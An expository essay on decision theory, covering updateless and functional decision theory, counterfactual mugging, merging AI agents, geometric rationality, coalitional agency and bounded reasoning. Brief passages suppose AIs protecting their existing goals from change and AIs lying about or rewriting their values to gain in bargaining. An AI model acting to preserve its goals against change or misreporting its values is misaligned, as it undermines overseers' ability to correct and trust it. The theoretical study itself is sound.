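In a February 2003 post to Extropians, Dai described an agent that doesn't revise its probabilities after an observation. As Yudkowsky quoted him, he imagined a printout of the millionth binary digit of pi that is wrong in 1% of the branches of the multiverse. Someone who sees a 0 and cares about her own future applies Bayes's rule and becomes 99% sure that the digit is 0. If she instead cares equally about all her copies, she can stay at 50%, because she already allows for 99% of them seeing the true digit.

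The difference matters if everyone who sees a 0 can take a bet that wins $1 if the digit is 0 and loses $L if it is 1. The first person accepts if 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.01 × L, so she accepts any loss below $99. The second counts the copies who will take the bet in each case and accepts if 0.5 × 0.99 × 1 is more than 0.5 × 0.01 × L, which gives the same limit. If she counted copies and also updated, she would accept any loss below 0.99² / 0.01² = $9,801, because she would be using the same evidence twice.

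Around the same time, Yudkowsky argued on the AGI list that AIXI would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. AIXI treats its environment as a separate program that responds to its actions, so it cannot represent that the same computation is choosing on both sides. Dai doubted that game theorists accepted Hofstadter's principle. Yudkowsky replied that Dai's own definition of expected utility already implied the principle, because the definition weights each state of the multiverse by its probability given that one chooses the act.

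Yudkowsky summarised his rule, the Golden Law, for Extropians on 20 May 2003, having already presented it on the AGI list. Its descriptive part is that sufficiently similar decision processes give the same or correlated outputs, however far apart they are. Its prescriptive part is to choose "as if your decision controlled the Platonic output" of the mathematical object that represents your decision system. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, that object returns either "cooperate" for both players or "defect" for both. Each player gets a higher payoff if both cooperate, so even selfish players who follow the rule will cooperate.

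The summary was a reply to Finney, who thought that game theorists would call cooperation irrational even if it led to higher payoffs. Three years later Finney (2006), in *Superrationality*, was still sceptical, while Allbright thought Hofstadter had found something that standard game theory left out. The Golden Law applies to "sufficiently similar" processes, but it includes no method for measuring how similar two people's reasoning is.

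### Updateless decision theory

Dai combined these ideas in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He treated the agent as a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns an output Y. The universe is a larger program that runs S. Choosing Y has consequences wherever something runs S with input X, and wherever a different program always gives the same answer as S. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may have run such a program before filling the box.

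The agent cares about a list of programs P₁, P₂, …, any of which might be its universe. Let E₁, E₂, … be complete histories of how they run. For each possible output Y, the agent assigns a probability P_Y to every combination of histories, and it returns the Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …).

This is still an expected utility, but Dai's agent calculates it with its original probabilities and uses X only to identify which of its outputs it is choosing. An ordinary Bayesian agent would first use X to rule out some universes and raise the probabilities of the rest. Other people named Dai's approach updateless decision theory.

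In many problems, not updating makes no difference. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability of red. Its average score is higher the closer its probabilities are to the true proportions. Its answer after seeing one red ball affects its score only in histories that begin with a red ball. In those histories, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so its best answer is 4/9, which Bayes's rule also gives.

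The two approaches give different answers to counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor is asking for the money.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
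|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, it is clearly better to be someone who will pay, but after you see heads, paying can only lose you $100. Causal and evidential agents that update on the coin both refuse, while an updateless agent pays because that policy has the higher average payoff. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect, since the average gain from a policy of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 × d − $50, where d is how much your willingness to pay raises the chance of a prize after tails. This is positive if d is above one percentage point.

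An updating agent that foresaw the game would give almost $4,950 for a device that forced it to pay. Good's theorem that free evidence can't lower expected utility doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that nothing in the world responds to how the agent would use the evidence. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai later discussed axioms, based on Savage's, that characterise expected utility maximisation with Bayesian updating, and observed that counterfactual mugging violates one of them.

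A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests a shorter rule, that the agent should respond to input X with whatever its creator would have written for X in a complete table of answers, given enough time to prepare one. The rule takes the designer's point of view, as bounded optimality does, but without the limits on computing. The new element is that the environment may respond to the program itself as well as to the acts it produces.

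In February 2010 Dai corrected the theory. Suppose two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each must choose A or B. They win only if they choose differently. The 2009 agent evaluates its output for each number separately, and nothing in the problem favours A or B for either number. The corrected version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies, so it can select "A if 1, B if 2" and win every time, provided both copies settle on the same one of the two winning policies. It also selects option 1 directly in the game with the TVs, because everyone choosing 1 yields 10 and everyone choosing 2 yields 7. But the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of inputs. An agent with two outputs has about a million policies for 20 possible inputs and about a trillion for 40.

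Dai left two large problems unsolved. First, he gave his agent a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that estimates the consequences of each output, but he didn't know how it should work. He also called maximising expected utility "a temporary placeholder" until someone learned how to deal with mathematical uncertainty. The second problem was how to translate a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

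A variant of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a digit of pi. An agent that considers odd and even equally likely would want to be the type that pays. If it later proves that the digit is even but still refuses to update, it will keep making sacrifices for a world it knows is logically impossible. If it does update, its designer will wish that it didn't. Not updating on a coin toss is also strange, but the coin could at least have landed the other way.

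### Rationality as winning

In April 2009 Yudkowsky defended the phrase "rationality is systematized winning" with Newcomb's problem in mind. He thought a theory's definition of rationality was wrong if people who were irrational by its standard predictably left with a million dollars and those who were rational by it left with a thousand. By "winning" he meant consistent and predictable success, since a lottery winner may have chosen badly. Several commenters thought "maximise expected utility" already covered this, but causal and evidential decision theorists both accept that formula, and the slogan was a way to judge between them.

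Causal theorists replied, as Allan Gibbard and William Harper wrote in 1978, that if a predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will be rich. Finney made the same point in the message that Yudkowsky answered in 2003. On this view, one should compare people whose boxes have the same contents, and among them those who take both boxes always get $1,000 more. Those who take one box are usually richer because the predictor gave them a better pair of boxes.

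Yudkowsky answered that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what you choose, not why you choose it. He told causal theorists not to envy other people's choices, because "your decision can be whatever you like". One commenter imagined a predictor that fills the box only if you are irrational. Rational agents would lose in that problem because of how they think, whatever they choose, so losing doesn't count against any theory. Yudkowsky's answer shows that Newcomb's problem is different, but a causal theorist can still object that the prediction is no longer up to you by the time you choose.

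Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, argued that on a large class of problems causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate agents that follow his theory if they could. A causal agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next year has a causal reason to become someone who takes one box. But if the predictor made its prediction last year, she has no such reason and will still take both boxes. Parfit's objection that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally also applies here.

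Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer presented a harder case for causal theorists in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. He has put $3 in each box that he predicted you would not buy, and his predictions are right 75% of the time. He can't have predicted that you would buy both, so at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. By the causal calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, so you should buy it. But whichever box you buy will be empty 75% of the time, so you get back an average of $0.75 for your $1. The seller isn't rewarding irrationality, since anyone can keep their money by not buying.

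### Criticism of functional decision theory

According to *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the discussions led to a workshop and then a mailing list on decision theory. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *Functional Decision Theory*, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and chooses the output that would have the best results. An agent following the 2010 theory would already take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with a copy of itself. It would also chew the gum, because the gene affects health without computing the agent's decision.

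The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had reviewed the paper for a journal, published his objections in 2018. In one example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He follows functional decision theory, as did his father, who faced the same choice. If the theory advised against having children, the son would probably not exist, so it tells him to have them. Schwarz thought this was plainly bad advice for a person who already exists. People who follow the theory also end up worse off than causal theorists in the same position, which is awkward for anyone who judges decision theories by how well their followers do.

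William MacAskill gave another example in 2019. You must take one of two boxes, and taking the right-hand one costs you $100. A predictor that errs only once in a trillion trillion times put a bomb in the left-hand box if it predicted that you would take the right-hand one. You can see the bomb, along with a note explaining that the predictor expected you to take the right-hand box.

Functional decision theory implies that you should take the left-hand box and die. Defenders accept this result because someone with that policy almost never finds a bomb. Even if dying is as bad as losing $10 million, the expected cost of the policy is $10⁷ × 10⁻²⁴ = $10⁻¹⁷, compared with $100 for always taking the right-hand box. MacAskill replied that the person looking at the bomb knows they are in the rare case. The dispute is the same as in counterfactual mugging, except that keeping to the policy here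 means losing your life instead of $100.

MacAskill also doubted that there is always a fact about which function a physical object computes. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no minus sign wherever ours shows one. If people in that country read a minus sign as "negative", the calculator gives the negative of every answer, but if they read it as "positive", it computes the same function as ours. Which function it computes therefore depends on how people read the display, yet a functional decision theorist's choice could depend on which function it is.

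The theory also needs an account of what would happen if a function had a different output. If S returns "both boxes", then "S returns one box" is a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary logic anything follows from it. Causal decision theory uses more familiar counterfactuals, because a person's hand could physically have reached for a different box.

### Dai's doubts and the debate since 2023

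In September 2023 Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track, and he listed problems that had no definitive solution he knew of.

Some of them concern values. The theory's utility function ranks whole histories, so it can't express a wish that people seem to have, that things go well for *me* in particular, such as the amnesiac prisoner's wish for a short sentence. The theory also turns disagreements about anthropic probabilities into differences in preference, as with the $0.80 ticket. Dai asked whether this was correct, and where those preferences were supposed to come from.

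There is another problem with the idea of winning. Suppose two updateless agents and one causal agent play a prisoner's dilemma with Hofstadter's payoffs, in randomly chosen pairs, without knowing which agent they face. Each updateless agent has an even chance of meeting the other. If both cooperate, each expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, and if both defect, each gets 1, so they cooperate. The causal agent defects against a cooperator and gets 5. It wins, but only because the others aren't like it. If all three were causal agents, each would get 1.

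Dai also pointed out that agents can compete to commit themselves first. If two agents each refuse to update on what the other will do, both may commit to demands that the other won't accept. Nobody had found a satisfactory way to have agents refuse to update on mathematical facts as well. The theory also assumes that an agent can examine its own source code and work out which other programs give the same answers. People can't do this, so it is unclear how they should judge whether a stranger's choice is linked to theirs.

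In a 2024 study, Oesterheld and colleagues tested how language models respond to Newcomb-like problems. The models differed in which theory they favoured, and those that reasoned better about these problems tended to give more evidential answers. This doesn't show that the evidential answers are correct. In November 2025 Dai included decision theory in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to make clear to other people. In March 2026 a LessWrong commenter still linked to the 2009 post in a discussion of the independence axiom.

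## Agents that merge: Wei Dai's 2008 argument for a wider definition, and its successors

In 2008, Dai asked on SL4 what happens when two agents with different goals decide to merge. He concluded that the new agent might have to violate the axioms of expected utility. The updateless decision theory he published a year later has a single utility function, however many copies of the agent act on it.

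### Trading and merging

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because the people who run a company have interests of their own.

Two AIs have the same options, but Dai thought merging would be far more attractive to them. They could build a third AI whose utility function is a weighted average of theirs, and give it all their information and assets. The new AI would have no private interests, so they would need to check it only once, while building it. If this is right, a society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one is left. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves could all adopt a common utility function, with a trusted third party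 to enforce the agreement. That process might stop when two groups remain, since nobody would be left to act as the third party.

In a note for decision theorists, Dai added that the new AI would average the original AIs' priors as well as their utilities. Less than two months later, he had found a problem with each average.

### Paperclips and staples

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined an AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. A second AI has the same goal for staples. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each.

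Suppose a merged AI would have an 80% chance of success pursuing paperclips and an 82% chance pursuing staples. The table gives the expected utility of each plan for the two original AIs.

| Plan | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue paperclips | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Pursue staples | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

A merged AI that maximises the sum will pursue staples for certain. The paperclip AI can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Both AIs might accept the coin toss, but no choice of weights makes a merged expected utility maximiser strictly prefer it. If the paperclip AI's utility has a weight of about 0.506, the three plans tie, and the merged AI has no reason to toss the coin. With any other weight, it pursues one of the goals for certain.

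Strictly preferring the coin toss to both sure plans violates independence. By completeness, the merged AI must like one of the sure plans at least as much as the other. Suppose it likes staples at least as much as paperclips. By independence, it must keep that preference when each plan is mixed half and half with staples. The first mixture is just staples and the second is the coin toss, so the AI must like staples at least as much as the coin toss. If it likes paperclips at least as much as staples, the same argument applies with the goals exchanged.

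Dai inferred that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. He suggested that theorists had devised the standard definition of rationality for individuals, whereas an AI may have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group. He concluded that "we need an expanded definition of what rationality is".

When Dai later repeated the example on LessWrong, a commenter proposed that the AIs toss the coin first. They would hand their power to a device they both trust, and the new AI would get the winner's utility function and be an ordinary expected utility maximiser. In a more general version, the parties bargain over a probability for each possible set of weights, then draw the weights at random.

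This is a practical way to merge, but it only moves the departure from the axioms to before the toss, when the pair prefers the coin to either sure plan. One can answer that a pair of agents has no preferences, only a procedure that both accept. That answer is less convincing for a single AI designed from the start to serve a whole society, a case Dai also mentioned.

An early toss also has to be binding, because the loser would gain by backing out, and the parties have to agree on the odds. Suppose that in a war the paperclip AI would succeed half the time, the staple AI would succeed a fifth of the time, and otherwise neither would. If q is the chance that the coin selects paperclips, the paperclip AI does better than war if 0.80q is more than 0.5, and the staple AI does better if 0.82(1 − q) is more than 0.2. Any q between about 0.63 and 0.76 satisfies both, so the paperclip AI would reject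 a fair coin. Expected utility theory doesn't determine which of these odds to use.

### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that explains why a merged agent has so few options. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, summarises it. Suppose several agents have utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ, and we want a collective utility function U that respects unanimity, so that if every agent likes x at least as much as y, so does the group. Then U must have the form

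U = b + a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ,

where b is any number and no aᵢ is negative. The theorem assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, with the same probabilities.

In the main step of the proof, unanimity implies that two options are equally good for the group if they give every member the same expected utility, so the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities. If two options are mixed half and half, each member's utility for the mixture is halfway between their utilities for the two options, because they maximise expected utility. The group also maximises expected utility, so its utility for the mixture must be halfway too. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant, because no other function always behaves like this.

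The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to treating a society as an expected utility maximiser. Suppose two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided. If society is indifferent about which of them gets it, independence implies that society is also indifferent between tossing a coin and giving it to the first person. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. He therefore rejected independence for society, though he accepted it for individuals.

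Dai's example has the same structure as Diamond's, but the motive is different. The paperclip AI doesn't care about fairness and won't agree to a merger that gives it no chance. This makes one defence of Harsanyi's assumptions less helpful. A defender can say that losing a fair toss is a different and better outcome than never having had a chance, just as defenders of expected utility add regret to the outcomes in the Allais problem. But neither of Dai's AIs assigns utility to losing fairly, so the merged AI would need a value that neither holds, and a weighted sum of their utilities can't supply one.

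### The safe

In Dai's other example, two AIs have different beliefs. They find an alien artefact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. The next day they can try to open it, at a cost of $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ because their priors differ.

If the AIs stayed separate, each would try its own guess, with an expected utility of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is better than 2. A merged AI with the average of their priors would give each guess a probability of about 0.45, so trying one would have an expected utility of only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and it would leave the safe alone. Both AIs expect to do better by staying separate, so they don't merge.

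A different prior would not help, as long as the merged AI counts both parties' gains equally and each AI gains only from its own guess. At most one combination is right, so the probabilities of the two guesses add up to at most 1. The two attempts are therefore worth at most 3 together, while the other uses of the money are worth 4. If the merged AI took about nine tenths of its beliefs and values from one party, it would try that party's guess but not the other's, so the other party would still expect to do better on its own.

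Economists had already proved general results of this kind. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser considered methods for combining group members' beliefs into one prior and, separately, their values into one utility function. They showed that no such method always respects unanimous preferences unless one member's views prevail. Philippe Mongin later proved similar results within Savage's theory. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that everyone has the same beliefs.

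Mongin also questioned whether a group should always respect unanimity. The two AIs agree that both attempts should go ahead, but only because each is confident of something the other considers almost certainly false. Mongin called such agreement spurious. An outsider who can compare the AIs' utilities knows that the attempts will take 4 from their total utility and add at most 3, and could reasonably think the merged AI is right to refuse. But Dai wanted to know which mergers the AIs would accept, and each expects 2.7 from its own attempt.

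### Shifting weight to the better predictor

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out how a machine should act for two parties who disagree about the facts. The parties choose the machine's policy in advance, and each judges it by their own beliefs and utility function. They want a Pareto optimal policy, one that can't be improved for one party without making the other worse off. The proof assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees.

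A simpler statement of the result appears in Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if there are starting weights w₁ and w₂ such that the machine, after any observations o, chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(U₁ given o) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(U₂ given o).

P₁(o) is the probability party 1 assigned to those observations, given the machine's earlier actions, and E₁ is the expected value under party 1's beliefs. The machine therefore uses each party's beliefs to judge what is good for that party, and over time gives more weight to the party that better predicted what the machine observed.

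The formula follows from choosing the policy in advance. An optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities. Each expected utility is a sum over everything the machine might observe, weighted by that party's probabilities. Collecting the terms for one set of observations gives the expression above.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a robot that must divide a cake. Alice and Bob each get a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot halves the cake, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives all of a red cake to Alice and all of a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

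Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, halving it scores 0.45 × 20 + 0.05 × 20 = 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. A robot with fixed weights can't do this. It gives Alice everything if her weight is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if her weight is below 1/3, and otherwise halves the cake. However it breaks ties, at least one of them expects less than 27.

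In effect, the robot settles a bet between Alice and Bob. If Alice gives each thing the robot observes a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.5, her weight relative to his grows about sixfold after ten observations and about 9,100-fold after fifty. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after losing their bets.

With equal weights, the formula gives both attempts a value of 0.5 × 2.7 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 2.7, compared with 2 for leaving the safe alone, so the agent prefers the attempts. This agent doesn't violate independence. Critch shows that it acts like an expected utility maximiser who thinks a hidden coin has determined whether party 1 or party 2 has the correct beliefs and values. The weights change exactly as the probabilities of those two possibilities would under Bayes's rule. Critch calls the coin a fiction, because no fact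 about the world settles whose utility function is correct. The safe example is therefore a reason to stop averaging beliefs and values separately, but not to give up an axiom.

The case of paperclips and staples is harder. The theorem allows the machine to choose a policy at random, once, before it starts, so flipping a fair coin to choose between the two plans is Pareto optimal, but so is pursuing staples for certain. The coin maximises the weighted sum only at the weight of 0.506, where every mixture of the two plans ties, so the weights can't be used to single out the coin. Critch suggests changing the parties' utility functions very slightly to break such ties, but acknowledges that Pareto optimality isn't enough. Ignoring one party completely is also Pareto optimal. A full account would have to ensure that each party gets at least what it could get without an agreement, and deal with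 parties who lie about their beliefs or values.

### Geometric rationality

A rule that does select the coin comes from Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, began a series of essays on what he calls geometric rationality. For a group whose members have utility functions U₁, …, Uₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ, the rule is to choose the option that maximises

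w₁ log E(U₁) + … + wₙ log E(Uₙ).

This is the expected logarithm of a party's expected utility, if each weight is treated as the chance of being that party. With equal weights, maximising it means choosing the option with the largest product of the parties' expected utilities.

For paperclips and staples, the fair coin gives a product of 0.40 × 0.41 = 0.164, and either sure plan gives 0. If the coin selects paperclips with probability q, the product is 0.80q × 0.82(1 − q), which is largest when q is one half. The chances of 0.80 and 0.82 don't affect this result, because multiplying one member's utilities by a constant doesn't change which option has the largest product. The rule therefore needs no common unit for the two AIs' utilities.

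It does need a common zero. The mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution measures each party's gain over what it would get without an agreement, and multiplies the gains. If war would give the stronger paperclip AI an expected utility of 0.5 and the staple AI 0.2, the product to maximise is (0.80q − 0.5) × (0.82(1 − q) − 0.2), and the best q is about 0.69. The paperclip AI then has an expected utility of about 0.55 and the staple AI about 0.25, so both do better than in a war.

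*unpacking geometric rationality*, a December 2025 reconstruction of the theory, describes the zero point as a major unsolved difficulty. Two losses multiply to a positive number, so the parties must first exclude options that leave anyone worse off than no agreement. With three or more parties, the alternative to a full agreement may be a smaller coalition, and it is unclear which alternative should count as zero. If two groups that each follow the rule merge, they must also choose whether to set zero by the groups' alternatives or by those of their individual members.

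Garrabrant knew that the rule violates independence, and defended the violation with the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may get a job in California that he would love, while Alice likes California no more than Boston. The following utilities fit the example.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
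| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Without California as an option, Atlanta has a product of 3 × 2 = 6 and Boston has 2 × 5 = 10, so they choose Boston. Now suppose they have an 80% chance of going to California and must decide in advance where to live if the job falls through. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, for a product of 18.48. With Boston, Alice expects 2 and Bob expects 9, for a product of 18. They now choose Atlanta, so mixing both cities with the same chance of California has reversed their preference.

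Garrabrant thinks this is reasonable. California would benefit Bob greatly, so it is fair for Alice to get her way if they don't go there. If the job falls through, the couple keep to the plan and move to Atlanta rather than reconsidering as if California had never been possible, much as an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging.

A critic on LessWrong answered that the couple can satisfy the axioms if their utility function depends on whether Bob gets the offer. Ending up in Atlanta after losing a chance of California would then be a different outcome from ending up there without having had that chance. As in the Allais problem, it is hard to say where such redescriptions should stop. Another critic argued that Alice and Bob would both do better if Bob promised to compensate Alice for moving to Boston. Garrabrant replied that he had chosen a decision so large that Bob might not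 be able to compensate her efficiently.

The couple's choice also depends on the zero point. Adding 10 to all of Alice's utilities would change nothing in expected utility theory, but here the products become 12.2 × 8.4 = 102.48 for Atlanta and 12 × 9 = 108 for Boston, so the couple would switch back to Boston. Their departure from independence therefore looks fair only if the original zero means something, such as how well Alice would live without Bob.

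According to *unpacking geometric rationality*, nobody can prove that dropping independence is right, so people have to compare what the two kinds of agent do and decide which seems wiser. Savage and Allais reached much the same position in 1952, but Allais wanted to drop the axiom to allow for one person's attitude to risk, whereas Garrabrant wants to allow for fairness between people, or between one person's conflicting desires.

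### Coalitional agency

Fair odds are little use if the loser won't accept the result. In 2025 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made this problem central to his account of agents as coalitions of smaller agents that cooperate and compete. He wanted the account to cover parts of a mind as well as people, companies and countries. *Coalitional agency* (2024) had raised the idea while discussing whether the goals of more intelligent AIs will converge on something very simple. AIs may prevent this by protecting their existing goals.

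Ngo objected to merging by a weighted sum because it gives the parties a reason to lie. Suppose a merged agent can give a cake to Alice, who values it at 6, or to Bob, who values it at 5. If the agent relies on what they report, Bob can get the cake by reporting 7. Ngo therefore expected agents that can't verify one another's honesty to adopt a procedure in which each does best by following the rules. When two people share a cake, for example, one can cut it and let the other choose a piece.

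Ngo suggested that a larger coalition could combine its members' predictions through a betting market, choose plans by auction and settle its values by voting. The market prices would serve as the coalition's beliefs and the votes as its goals. He regarded Critch's result as some evidence for this, since it also gives influence to those who predict well. He presented this as a tentative hypothesis and had no theorem showing that bargaining agents would choose such a system.

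One commenter thought that merged agents would still maximise expected utility. Two AIs would change their agreement whenever both could gain, and any agreement that can't be improved in this way maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps after a coin toss to settle a tie. Ngo replied that agents who don't trust each other may be unable to reach such an agreement. If Bob gave Alice complete power on condition that she took his interests into account, she would have little reason to keep her promise. Each might therefore keep some power, as people do in a democracy, even if this made their decisions less efficient.

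Another critic thought that such coalitions would be unstable, because the members could pick a leader at random. Ngo answered that this would usually be wasteful. In Critch and Russell's cake example, each party has an expected utility of 15 if a randomly chosen leader keeps the whole cake, but 20 if they split it evenly.

Whether AIs could trust each other more than people do depends partly on how they are built. A commenter described a procedure, proposed by Tim Freeman, in which one AI lets a new one replace it. Both parties watch the new AI being built, so they know exactly what code it runs. Ngo thought this would work for code with an explicit utility function, but not for a neural network whose goals nobody can read. An AI could also claim that it gets very angry without cake, and then rewrite itself to make the claim true.

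The same commenter worried that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, others will feel pressure to simplify their goals to join. People might do this before they understand what they value. Ngo replied that most agents don't want simpler goals, so they have a strong reason to cooperate to reduce the pressure.

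## Formal theories of the limited reasoner since 2015

Dai, Critch and Garrabrant studied mergers between agents that can work out the expected utility of every option. Most real agents can't, because thinking takes effort and the mathematics or the world may be too complicated for them. Since 2015 researchers have developed several formal theories of rational choice for agents with these limits. Some researchers have continued the work of Simon and Good on the effort thinking takes, and others have taken up Dai's question of how to bet on a digit of pi.

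### Planning when each step has a cost

In 2020 the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out resource-rational analysis, which explains human thought by assuming that the brain makes the best use of its limited resources. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) summarises the idea in a formula. The heuristic that someone should use in an environment E is

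h* = argmax over h in H_B of E[u(result) − cost(t_h, ρ)].

H_B is the set of heuristics the person's brain B can carry out, and u(result) is how much the person values the result. The cost is what they give up by spending mental resources ρ for the time t_h the heuristic takes. The formula is a version of bounded optimality with a brain in place of a computer.

Psychologists mostly use the formula to explain behaviour. They make assumptions about the brain's basic operations and the resources each one uses, derive the best strategy, and compare it with what people do. Researchers can also use the formula as a standard for grading people. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores the planning strategies of both people and computer algorithms by the expected return of the decision each strategy leads to, minus λ for each planning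 operation.

Suppose a traveller can go left or right. Each route has a first stop, worth 1 or −1 with equal chance, and a last stop, worth 10 or −10 with equal chance. Looking up a stop reduces her total by 1. If she looks up nothing, she expects 0. If she looks up the last stop on the left, half the time she finds a 10 and goes left, and otherwise she goes right and expects 0, so this strategy is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Looking up the first stop on the left is worth only 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. She should therefore look up the last stop on one route and then choose. If the large amounts were at the first stops, she should look up a first stop instead.

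Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, tested whether people plan like this. They modelled planning as a series of mental operations that build a decision tree, a diagram of possible actions and where each leads. The optimal strategy for a given environment maximises the expected utility of the finished plan minus a penalty for the operations used. They described simpler heuristics in the same terms, so every model assigned an exact probability to each possible sequence of operations. They tracked people's mouse movements during a planning task and compared them with the models' predictions.

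People changed their strategies to suit the environment. The optimal model broadly matched their planning and explained it better than any single heuristic, but people departed from the model in systematic ways. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, a forerunner of this study, used two experiments to compare people's planning with the model and to test its predictions about how planning should change with the environment.

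*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* tests a similar prediction outside the laboratory, using many online games and a chess engine. Players took longer over moves where thinking was more useful, and this tendency was linked to their expertise. Their timing also reflected uncertainty about how much thinking would help and the drawback of using up the clock. These results support the theory as a description of people, but a player can divide her time sensibly between moves and still think badly about each one.

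The costs of mental operations are hard to observe, which makes the theory hard to refute. In the example of the two routes, looking up one last stop and then choosing is the best strategy for any cost between about 0.17 and 5. Looking up nothing is best if the cost is above 5, and looking up several stops may be best if it is very low. If every look costs the same, the theory still rules out looking up one first stop and then choosing, because looking up a last stop instead gains ten times as much. To explain a traveller who looks up one first stop and then chooses, a researcher could suppose that looking far ahead costs at least 4.5 more than looking nearby. If researchers may choose a separate cost for each operation, they can explain almost any behaviour.

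Callaway and colleagues suggest that the departures they found might come from further mental constraints that nobody has identified yet. This may be true, but someone would have to measure the constraints in one task and use them to predict behaviour in another. Otherwise the explanation is no better than assuming whatever constraints fit the behaviour already observed.

Another objection is that resource-rational analysis relies on evolution to give the brain the best heuristics. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the problem evolution would have to solve is intractable, meaning roughly that the computation needed grows beyond any practical limit. The proof also applies to the idea, associated with Gigerenzer, that evolution gave people a toolbox of simple heuristics. The objection resembles Das's complaint that bounded optimality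 only moves the burden of rationality from the agent to the designer.

AI safety researchers have also taken an interest in the theory. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), they face the problem of aligning AI systems with people whose mental abilities are limited and whose preferences may not be rational.

### A market in mathematical statements

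The traveller knows the chance of finding a 10 at a last stop, but someone who can't work out a piece of mathematics has no such figure to start from. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write in *Logical Induction* that when the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were tempted to put more confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They had no principled way to decide how much more.

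"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.75. A slow process of deduction proves more theorems every day, and the reasoner should arrive at sensible prices for statements long before this process proves or disproves them.

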